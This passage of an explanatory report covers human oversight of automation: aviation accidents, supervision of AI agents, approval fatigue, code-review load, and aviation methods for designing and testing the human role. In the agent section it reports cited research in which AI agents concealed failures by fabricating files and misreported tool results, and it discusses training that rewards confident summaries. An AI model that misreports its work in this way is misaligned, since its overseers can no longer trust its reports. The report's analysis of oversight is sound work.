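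In another case, air traffic control told a crew to level off 2,000 feet lower than planned, but the crew did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. When it was time to descend, every display indicated that the descent mode was on, but the aircraft stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, it had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

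Twenty pilots then flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that contained situations of this kind. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes, and six were finishing their training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 gave a procedure that left the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the throttle would have pushed the engines back up to take-off power. Seven did not know any way to leave the landing-approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals.

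Many of the pilots did not know they had these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Pilots could get through ordinary flights with a few familiar modes, so they seldom met the situations that would have corrected their misunderstandings. The displays also did little to help them work out what the automation was doing. More flying hours will not fix a misunderstanding that ordinary flights never expose, so pilots need to practise the rare cases in a simulator.

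The same problem can occur on an office computer. Depending on its mode, an AI assistant asked to tidy a folder may delete files or only list the ones it proposes to delete. The only difference the employee can see may be a small label in the corner of the window.

### Who has the last word in the cockpit

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, differ on what should happen when the person and the machine disagree. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as hard. The pilot can steer freely within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and other conditions in which the aircraft flies safely, but the controls prevent her from leaving it. Boeing's limits are soft, so the aircraft warns the pilot but lets her exceed them if she insists.

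A drug pump can block every dose above a maximum (a hard limit) or warn the nurse and let her continue (a soft limit). A hard limit is better if most attempts to exceed it are slips, while a soft limit is better if the nurse often has information that the pump lacks, such as that the patient has built up a tolerance. A hard limit also depends on the pump's data, so it could block the right dose if the recorded body weight is wrong.

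Kahn and colleagues favor neither company's approach. Both companies' aircraft have very good safety records, and the researchers conclude that either approach can work if the company applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Their two case studies are accidents in which the company did not do this or in which doing it was not enough.

### The 737 MAX: a crew that did not react as planned

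Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, MCAS, to help prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so because of false sensor readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The crew of a third flight narrowly avoided a crash.

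Before a new aircraft carries passengers, its maker classifies each possible failure by how dangerous it would be. The classification depends partly on how engineers expect pilots to respond. If they assume that a crew will recognise the failure and correct it promptly, they can rate it as less dangerous, and the design needs less protection against it. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on the three flights and did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's classification.

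The pilots could override MCAS, as Boeing's philosophy requires. But Kahn and colleagues report that Boeing had not explained the new software well to them, which may have broken another of its principles, to design for what pilots already know from training and experience. The power to override a system is of little use to someone who can't tell that the system is moving the aircraft. A hospital also relies on people to notice a system's errors when it accepts a tool with a known error rate because "the nurse will catch it". It should test whether nurses do catch the errors, on the ward and without telling them what to look for.

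### Air France 447: a true alarm among many

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the French investigators' final report, ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then made control inputs that stalled the aircraft, and they did not recognise the stall although a stall alarm was sounding.

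The stall warning was correct, but it came among so many other alerts that it was very hard to see what was happening. Airbus's protections normally make a stall very unlikely, so the crew had little reason to expect one. On this flight, the hard limit that protects against stalls and the autopilot dropped out together when the speed readings became unreliable, so the pilots had to fly by hand without a safeguard they were used to. Critics also blamed a loss of manual flying skill, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

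In both accidents, the designers counted on the pilots to take over but gave them too little help in understanding what had gone wrong. Boeing's pilots had the authority to overrule the software but little understanding of it, and the Air France crew had to take control when the instruments were hardest to read. Neither accident shows that one company's philosophy is worse.

### The four steps of a takeover

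In a takeover, a person has to notice that something has changed, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it, and each of these steps can fail separately.

In the Los Angeles simulation, the researchers switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display where the indications had disappeared. People find it harder to spot something that has disappeared than something that has started flashing.

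**Understand.** The Air France crew knew at once that the autopilot was off. They did not work out that the aircraft was stalling.

**Decide.** The three 737 MAX crews faced the same fault and responded in different ways.

The 16 pilots who would have left the automatic throttle on correctly decided to abort the take-off, but their procedure would not have aborted it.

Designers can choose a suitable remedy if they know which step in a driver's response fails. If a driver at 70 mph needs one second to notice an alert, three to understand the situation, one to decide and one to brake or steer, the car travels almost 190 metres in those six seconds. A louder alarm can shorten only the first second. An alert that also shows what the car has failed to recognise, such as an outline of the stationary lorry ahead, may shorten the three seconds the driver needs to understand the situation.

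These times are invented, and real drivers vary. A test that stops timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel will also underestimate how long a takeover takes, because people can grab the wheel before they know what is wrong. Time alone is not enough, either. In many of the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, but the drivers probably never got past the first step.

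How much time a person has to take back control depends largely on the machine. A driver has seconds, while a pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes. Software can often stop and wait until the user understands the situation, which in principle makes it easier to supervise.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, usually chosen by a language model, and uses tools such as file editors, web browsers or payment services. A person might ask one to repair a program and come back an hour later. Agents often ask for permission along the way, so the same person uses and supervises the system.

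Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can rarely be relied on to supervise agents well, because using agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. A supervisor would have to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, tool choices and results, all of which arrive faster than she can read. Instead she gets a stream of approval requests, and after a while she approves them without paying much attention. They call this approval fatigue. It is a form of alarm fatigue with a more dangerous default, because clicking "approve" lets the agent act, whereas a nurse who ignores an alert leaves things as they are.

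An agent's account of its work is not a safe substitute for the record of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and research in which agents invented tools or misreported what a tool had returned. In another study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

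The most original part of their argument is a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions, including approvals. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a careful one that lists doubts. If the developer counts those approvals as success, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, whether or not the developer intends this, and the next user will be even less likely to look closely.

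The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it. Much of their other evidence comes from chatbots, older automation or developers' own accounts of their fatigue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that research on human oversight has mostly been about conventional AI.

### When output outruns review

The evidence on the quantity of work is better. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer, and ten months later the company was close to that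 goal.

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The company's target was based on completed pull requests, so it reflected the increase in output but not the heavier review load or the approvals without comment.

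Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they stopped paying attention. AI-written code drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers apparently still examined some changes closely, but there were too many to examine them all that way.

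### Designing the supervisor's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for developers and employers. Some resemble measures that help the triage nurse, such as asking for the person's own view first, planting known errors and scheduling work without AI. Others are specific to agents.

Bounded autonomy means deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking permission. This could matter most because it reduces the number of requests a supervisor must answer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, two of them harmful, and asks permission for each. Only 0.2% of the requests involve harmful actions, and at 30 seconds each, answering them all would take the supervisor more than eight hours. If the agent asks only before it deletes files, sends data outside the company or spends money, it might make 50 requests. If both harmful actions are among them, they make up 4% of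 the requests, and answering all 50 takes 25 minutes.

If a harmful action falls outside the listed categories, nobody sees it beforehand. The list therefore works like an alert threshold, and an employer should revise it after every incident or near miss.

Batch review shows the supervisor a finished piece of work instead of interrupting her at every step. It suits changes she can undo, such as edits to a draft. For changes she can't undo, such as payments, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the system stop before acting, possibly to offer her several options instead of one to accept. Ordinary software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether an invoice adds up.

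Audits can compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, which addresses misleading accounts more directly than telling users to be careful. Employers can also watch for signs that supervision is failing, such as approvals that take no longer when the task gets more complicated. The researchers warn that this monitoring is surveillance of staff, that managers may use the data for performance reviews, and that people will learn to produce good figures. For example, a reviewer who knows that the system times her can leave the window open while she does something else.

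They also want employers to have an agent's work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from it, and to drop targets that penalize careful reading. At the software company, for example, the only official target was for a figure that rose whenever a reviewer clicked "approve".

Nobody has tested all the items on the list together, and many rest on experiments with simpler tools. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them think, as the meal experiment found. They reject the argument that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because users rarely read such material closely and no interface can make up for a supervisor who has been approving requests for six hours.

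### Where supervision adds nothing

Some companies want to remove humans from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, human review is the bottleneck that prevents AI from speeding up software development. Opponents insist that a person must remain accountable at every step.

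The results from He and colleagues give the first camp some support. As the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell, the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. If the missing reviews would have caught many serious defects, one would expect more reversals or fixes.

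However, both measures are coarse. Somebody has to notice a defect before the change can be reversed, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. A weakness that attackers discover after a year would not appear in either figure. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and a company that abandons it may have nobody left who can take over when the agents fail.

Human involvement sometimes makes things worse, which is why Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. More often it doesn't help, because the person approves everything. These approvals take time and may make others less careful, since they believe somebody has checked. Mitchell and colleagues reject the claim that better-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because people with conflicting needs will always disagree about what an agent should have done. That is a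 good reason to keep people in charge of what agents are for and what they may do, but it doesn't mean a person has to approve each step.

An employer can test whether a human review adds anything by planting errors that pass the automated checks and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch none of 60, their true catch rate is probably below 5%, and they would do more good setting the agent's limits or investigating its failures. If they catch a third, the employer should think carefully before removing them, even though they slow the work down.

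## Aviation methods for designing and testing the human role

Aviation engineers try to find out, while a design is still cheap to change, whether people can do the work a new system leaves to them. An employer who plants errors to see whether a reviewer catches them is testing later, when the job already exists. The engineers use a series of methods, each building on the results of the one before.

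The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is a neural network that helps airport control towers work out the order in which aircraft should use an airport's only runway. Skyway, a Spanish air traffic control company, has been developing it within HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, explains that ISA shows the order as numbers on the electronic strips that represent flights on a controller's screen. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, ISA may move it ahead of a waiting departure and give a one-line reason. The change takes effect after a short time unless the controller refuses it.

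### Describing the job

A team starts with a task analysis, which describes how controllers do the job without the tool. The analysts read the manuals, watch controllers at work and ask them to explain particular decisions. They then list the steps and, for each one, the information it requires, the ways it can go wrong and the time available.

The time available to act is often the most useful part of the analysis. Suppose an arriving aircraft is seven nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots, so it will land in 180 seconds. A departure needs 100 seconds from clearance until it has left the runway, and the controller wants 40 seconds in reserve. That leaves her 40 seconds to clear the departure for takeoff. If the arrival is flying at 170 knots, it will land in 148 seconds, and she has eight. A designer who knows the controller may have only eight seconds won't explain a change in a paragraph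 of text.

Task analysis describes the job before the tool arrives, but the tool will change the job. Dekker and Woods made the same objection to the Fitts list. Task analysis also tends to miss rare events. An analyst who spends two weeks in a control tower may never see an aircraft fail to leave the runway after landing, and controllers who recall such events leave out much of what they did automatically.

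### Dividing the work

The team then decides which steps ISA will take over, based on the task analysis and what it knows about the strengths of people and ISA. Kirwan warns against the left-over principle, which Bainbridge criticised, of giving people whatever the machine can't do.

The team also has to decide what happens when nobody acts. On a ten-step scale of automation from 1978, a machine at step 5 acts on its suggestion only if the person approves, and a machine at step 6 acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion in time. ISA works like step 6. Suppose it proposes 200 changes in a shift, four of them bad, and the controller rejects every bad change she looks at. Because she is often on the radio, 15% of the proposals time out before she looks at them. Under the veto rule, a bad change takes effect about three times in every five shifts. If ISA needed her approval, no bad changes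 would take effect, but about 29 good changes per shift would be lost.

The veto looks reasonable if the controller still has to clear each aircraft by radio, because she then has a second chance to notice a bad order. It would be much harder to defend if ISA also sent the clearances.

At this stage the 15% is a guess. A planned division of work also assumes that people will use the tool as intended. Controllers who tried ISA said they would probably use it when traffic was heavy, partly because they did not want their own skills to fade.

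### Predicting errors

Once the division is settled, the team tries to predict use errors and machine failures together. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. A group of designers and controllers combines each step with guide words such as "no", "late" or "more". For ISA, part of the resulting table might look like this:

| Guide word | What could happen | Possible consequence | Possible change to the design |
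|---|---|---|---|
| No | ISA stops updating, but the old numbers stay on the strips | The controller follows an outdated order | The numbers vanish if no update arrives |
| Late | A change appears after she has cleared a departure | Two aircraft head for the runway | ISA can't reorder aircraft that already have a clearance |
| Wrong | ISA has the wrong aircraft type and expects the wrong speed | The gap is too small, and a pilot has to abandon a landing | The strip shows the speed that ISA assumes |
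| More | Five changes arrive in one minute | She stops reading them | ISA holds back changes that save little time |

The first line illustrates an old rule of aviation design, that automation should never fail silently. Charles Billings included it among many other rules in the 1990s, after a series of accidents that followed the introduction of computer screens in cockpits.

Another method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts start with each instruction in the system and identify when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong moment would be dangerous. STPA is more systematic than HAZOP, but Kirwan considers HAZOP quicker to adapt.

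The group can list only what its members can imagine. Kirwan notes that nobody has a good model of when a particular kind of AI is likely to fail in a particular setting, or of how people and AI fail together. He calls complacency a catch-all term that doesn't let a team predict when it will occur. He also asks how a regulator can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail, a question that none of the methods in this series answers.

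### Mock-ups

A mock-up is a drawing or a clickable screen without a working AI behind it. The team draws the screen from the list of predicted errors and the information that each step requires, then asks a few controllers to talk through a scenario. The team lists what the controllers misread, miss, or look for but cannot find.

ISA uses an upward arrow to show that a flight has moved up the queue. A controller, used to watching aircraft climb and descend, could easily read the arrow as "climbing". Testing a mock-up would expose this confusion in an afternoon, when correcting it only means redrawing an icon. Kirwan points out that if nobody looks for such problems until the system is nearly finished, only the training can still be changed.

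Mock-ups can't reproduce the pressure of real work. A controller at a table will say she would notice a changed number, and she may believe it, but she isn't talking to four pilots at the time. A mock-up also contains only the mistakes its designer drew.

### Simulation with licensed users

In the most demanding step, licensed controllers use a working prototype in a realistic simulator. HAIKU tested ISA in Skyway's tower simulator in Madrid. Using licensed controllers matters because a student might miss a bad sequence for lack of knowledge, and the team would wrongly attribute the error to the screen.

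A good simulation includes unannounced failures. For ISA, the team could feed in a wrong aircraft type, or freeze the numbers on the strips while the traffic moves on, then measure how many controllers notice, how long they take and whether they recover. The first failure each controller encounters is the fairest test, because after that they are looking for the next one.

Simulators and licensed staff are expensive, so the groups are small. If 12 controllers each face one frozen display and all notice it, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 22%. Finding no misses in a group this small is therefore weak evidence against a failure that would be dangerous even at a 5% rate.

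HAIKU's results also show how hard it is to measure over-trust in a prototype. Kirwan reports that participants noticed when something was wrong, usually because of an error in the AI's database, and that they did not over-trust the tools because they knew they were prototypes. This is weak evidence of how closely they would watch a certified product after it had worked well for two years. He suggests simulations that last months instead of days or weeks, so that habits have time to form.

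### Measuring situation awareness by freezing the simulation

A controller may handle a scenario well without understanding it, sometimes by luck. To measure understanding directly, researchers use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed. The simulation stops at unpredictable moments, the screens go blank, and participants answer questions about the traffic. The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

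The questions follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. If 12 controllers each face four freezes without ISA and four with it, each question gets 48 answers in each condition.

| Question | Level | Correct without ISA | Correct with ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft is second in the order? | Perception | 40 (83%) | 44 (92%) |
| Why can't the next departure go now? | Comprehension | 38 (79%) | 31 (65%) |
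| Which arrival will be too close to the one ahead in three minutes? | Projection | 29 (60%) | 34 (71%) |
| All questions | | 74% | 76% |

The overall score barely changes. The separate scores suggest that controllers with ISA know the order better and see further ahead, but more often can't explain the order. That matters if ISA fails and they have to work out the next order themselves.

A low SAGAT score isn't always a problem. A controller who can read a number off a strip at a glance doesn't need to remember it, but can't see the strip while answering the questions. People who know a freeze is coming may also memorise what they expect to be asked.

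### Measuring workload with NASA's scale

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a scenario, the controller rates six kinds of load from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs, she picks the kind that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a kind becomes its weight.

| Kind of load | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
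|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 15 | 855 |

Her score is 855 / 15 = 57. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings, which here would give about 44, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

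No fixed score marks a workload as too high. A score of 57 is useful when compared with the same controller's score without ISA, or with her score in the ten minutes after ISA failed. The period after the failure needs its own rating because Kirwan expects work with AI to involve more quiet periods followed by intense ones, especially if the AI suddenly stops working, and a single rating for the whole session would average the two. The scale measures how hard the work felt, not how much spare capacity she had.

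### The cockpit rule CS 25.1302

Regulators decide how much of this work a company has to do. For the cockpits of large airliners, the central European rule is CS 25.1302, one of EASA's certification specifications. It covers equipment that the crew use from their seats. The rule asks for roughly three things:

- The crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks, in a clear form, within reach in the time available, and must be able to see the effects of what they do.
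- The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously as far as flying the aircraft is concerned, and must let the crew step in.
- As far as practicable, it must help the crew to manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service from crews acting in good faith.

The third requirement is the most unusual because it is based on the expectation that trained pilots will make mistakes, and it requires a design that helps them notice and undo those mistakes. It writes into regulation the view of foreseeable misuse that NHTSA and Tesla disagreed about.

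ISA falls outside CS 25.1302 because it is not in a cockpit. According to Kirwan, Europe has no equivalent rule for air traffic control, only comparable guidance from SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. Under that guidance, a team builds an argued case, with evidence, on roles, the interface, teamwork and the transition to real operations. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, has published its own guidance for AI in air traffic control and maintenance, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith and colleagues, 2025). It covers tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend ways to resolve a conflict.

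Holding ISA to the cockpit rule anyway exposes a difficulty with learned systems. A neural network might choose different orders in two situations that look the same to a controller, which would make it unpredictable to her even if both orders were good. A team could measure how predictable ISA is by showing controllers 50 traffic situations and asking them to predict its order before it appears.

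### What EASA adds for AI

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, the last finished version of its AI guidance, has a part on human factors with five headings. For ISA, they raise questions such as these:

| Heading | A question for ISA |
|---|---|
| Operational explainability | Is one line enough for a controller to judge a change in a few seconds? |
| Human-AI teaming | Who decides the order, and does she know it at every moment? |
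| Modality of interaction and style of interface | Should a change appear on the strip, as a sound or as speech? |
| Error management | Can she undo a change that she accepted by mistake? |
| Failure management | How does she learn that ISA has stopped, and what does she do then? |

About 35 of the 283 pages in EASA's paper cover human factors, and about two of those cover failure management. The paper is guidance that helps a company prepare for approval. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, not definitive requirements.

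Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, cite two experiments in which giving people more information about a system did not necessarily lead to better results. The information covered first what the system was doing, then its reasons, and finally its expected chance of success and its uncertainty. Their own study was a 25-minute workshop with 20 practitioners from a project that builds AI assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. One of the main questions from the workshop was whether these systems need to be teammates at all, or whether a good tool would be enough.

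EASA is developing binding rules, but they are not yet in force. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems are applied to aviation through aviation law. It covers Levels 1 and 2, which would include ISA. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the rules on controllers' licences and air traffic services among those it may change, so the second proposal probably matters more to a control tower than the first.

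The consultation on the first proposal was due to run for three months, until about February 2026, Unmanned Airspace reports. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation. Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June, was still a draft in September. The draft covers Level 3 and two further techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the roadmap's consolidation phase running until 2027.

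The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants a strict reading. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports its view that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for such uses. Whether ISA would meet that standard depends on what "understand" means. A controller can check ISA's one-line reason against the radar, for example that an arrival is coming in too fast, but she can't follow the network's calculation. ISA might pass if checking the reason is enough, but almost no neural network would pass if people had to follow the calculation.

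EASA has also told other regulators how it thinks about AI tools that airlines, maintenance companies and similar organisations use in their work. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. The rule is sensible, but a company can save money by declaring that its staff check everything. An inspector who looks for cracks in an X-ray image after the AI has marked it is not checking independently, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions showed. She would have to examine the image before seeing the AI's marks. EASA asks applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and such a company should be asked the same question.

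### HAIKU's 165 requirements

EASA's guidance covers what a regulator will want to see from a company, and HAIKU aimed to give designers something broader. Kirwan, a human factors specialist at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reviewed seven decades of the field and turned the lessons into questions that a design team answers with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", plus a justification. He counts 165 questions, 51 of which also appear in EASA's guidance, although his breakdown by area adds up to 167.

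| Area | Questions | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users help to identify hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether a person has enough information to take over if the AI unexpectedly hands back control |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether the user can see the data that the AI ignored |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
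| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are present to recover if the AI fails |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Whether users have seen examples of wrong advice in training, and whether they have displays that bypass the AI |
| Skills and training | 18 | New abilities and new courses |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the project applied the set to ISA and to two cockpit prototypes, typically spending a full day with each design team. One prototype, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot who has just been startled, for example by a lightning strike. It detects the reaction from breathing, heart rate and skin sensors, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The other, COMBI, proposes up to three alternative airports when a crew can't land where they planned. Its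 search takes less than a minute, while a crew can take 12 to 15 minutes.

The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues. Some concerned the display, such as whether the pilot can tell if the assistant is on. Others would have been harder to find by looking at a screen, such as whether its highlighting might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and whether a pilot who follows it from one instrument to the next loses track of the whole situation. All the teams found the exercise useful. A few "yes" answers came with revealing justifications. The FOCUS team answered "yes" on explanations, for example, but pilots had almost no time to read any in a sudden loss of control.

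Another "yes", recorded for all three prototypes, looks too generous. The question was whether the user trusts the AI without over-trusting it, and whether anyone has taught her to recognise its mistakes. According to the justification, nobody had taught the users to do this.

The evidence so far shows that the questions make designers think of things they had missed, but not that the resulting systems are safer. Nobody compared teams that used the set with teams that did not, and the teams themselves judged it useful. The last two areas, about a quarter of the questions, remained largely unanswered because the prototypes were too far from real use. The set also leaves out large language models, which Kirwan believes EU law currently rules out for safety-critical systems, so it doesn't cover much of the AI that other industries now buy.

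### Testing medical devices by user group

Medicine has adopted a simpler version of the same sequence. If errors in using a device could cause serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the maker to identify the critical tasks, in which a mistake could hurt someone, and then to test the finished design with people like its future users. Participants get the training that real users would get and work in realistic conditions without help from the tester. Afterwards, the tester asks them about each error and near miss to find out what in the design led to it.

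The FDA's 2016 guidance on these tests recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. For a triage tool, that could mean 15 nurses and 15 doctors, plus 15 managers if they set the alert threshold themselves. Nurses and managers do different tasks on different screens, so a mixed group of 15 would not properly test how either group uses the tool.

The number 15 has a simple basis in probability. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* randomly chosen participants is

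1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a problem affects 10% of users, a test with 15 randomly chosen participants has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of including at least one person who has it. Likewise, a group that makes up 10% of users, such as nurses who read English as a second language, will be missing from 21% of random samples of 15.

| Share of users affected | Chance that it appears among 15 | Participants for a 95% chance |
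|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A company that knows which users are at risk can recruit 15 of them instead of 299 people, and a problem that affects a third of that group will almost certainly appear. But the formula is a poor guide to how common a problem is. If one participant in 15 makes an error, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%.

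The figure of 15 was not meant to account for AI tools that make only occasional mistakes. Suppose that a triage tool errs on 5% of patients and each participant in a test handles ten. Only about 40% of participants, or six out of 15, will see at least one wrong rating. The test will mainly show whether people can use the tool when it is right. To learn how they handle its mistakes, the tester has to plant some, as a simulator team does.

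The FDA's advice on AI doesn't yet fill this gap. Curtis (2025), in *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)*, explains that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers how to manage a device over its lifetime and what a maker should submit for approval. She argues that the draft has significant implications for human factors, though it is not a human factors guidance.

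### Licensed pilots and everyone else

Aviation's methods work partly because airlines select pilots, authorities license them, and pilots train on a type of aircraft before flying it with passengers. Twelve pilots in a test therefore resemble the thousands who will use the equipment, at least in what they know. Chatbot users may have little in common, so twelve of them may not represent the rest. The same problem applies, less strongly, to nurses, who may move between wards with different tools after a short briefing on each.

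The second difference is that aviation products change less often. An airliner's maker has to show the regulator that any software change is safe, so a test result stays valid for years. An AI model may change every few weeks. If a simulation with 12 licensed users takes three months to prepare, run and analyse, its report will describe a version no longer in use. EASA wants companies to explain how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and misuse after release, and Kirwan calls the first six to 12 months of operation decisive. Monitoring can reveal that a model has got worse, but unlike a simulation, it does so only after real patients or passengers have encountered the problem.

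Aviation tools also have narrow jobs. A task analysis for ISA covers one runway, and ISA's developers trained it on tens of thousands of landings. EASA tells regulators to ask what a system is for, where its boundaries lie and what it should not be used for. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't list everything people will use it for, from tax returns to a child's fever, so the first method in the series has no list of tasks to start from. The maker can still choose the most dangerous foreseeable uses, such as questions about symptoms, and analyse those.

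Aviation's record is also a reason for caution. The industry had most of these methods when Boeing misjudged how crews would respond to an MCAS failure. The methods were still useful, because they required someone to write down an assumption about crew response, and investigators could later trace the error to it. A hospital that relies on a nurse to catch errors usually has no such record.

Users' lack of licences is also a reason for more testing, because designers need it to find out what users will do if they know less and vary more. HFES argues from the same facts that it is inappropriate to hold users accountable for the performance of AI systems when they often have a limited understanding of what those systems can do in a given situation, and that developers should be liable instead. This argument is weaker in aviation, because training gives pilots much of that understanding.

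Aviation methods transfer only partly to AI tools, and they work best where an employer buys one tool for one job and knows who will use it. A hospital's own staff can do a task analysis and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for a triage tool in a few days, without a simulator. Fifteen nurses can work through fictional patients, some with deliberately wrong ratings, in an ordinary training room. Whoever runs the session can freeze the screen and ask the nurses what is happening in the waiting room, at no extra cost.

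Model updates are harder to handle, but a hospital need not repeat all its testing for each one. It can keep 1,000 past cases and run each new version of the tool on them before it goes live. If the new version changes only 12 ratings, a doctor can review them in an hour. If it changes 200, or makes its errors on infants instead of adults, what the nurses have learned about the tool no longer applies, and the hospital should repeat the test with people before it switches.

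## Aviation methods for daily operation: crews, checks and incident reports

A hospital that has tested a new version of its triage tool with 15 nurses knows how they handled it that week. Over the following years, the nurses' habits change, new staff arrive, and the tool fails in ways that nobody thought to include in the test. Airlines have the same problem, so they train crews to work as teams, check every pilot at fixed intervals, and encourage staff to report their own mistakes.

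### Crew resource management

In December 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on, because its bulb had burnt out. The crew set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and turned their attention to the light. Somebody probably nudged a control column, which released the altitude setting, and nobody noticed the slow descent until just before the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people.

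In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet had left the runway, the captain insisted that it had, and the engineer did not press the point. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people. The following year a United captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His colleagues mentioned the fuel but never told him plainly that they had to land, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

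At Tenerife and Portland, a junior crew member had a doubt but did not get it across to the captain. At Miami, nobody was monitoring the altitude. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United introduced the first full training programme in 1981. Airlines call the method crew resource management (CRM), which means using all the people, information and equipment available to a crew.

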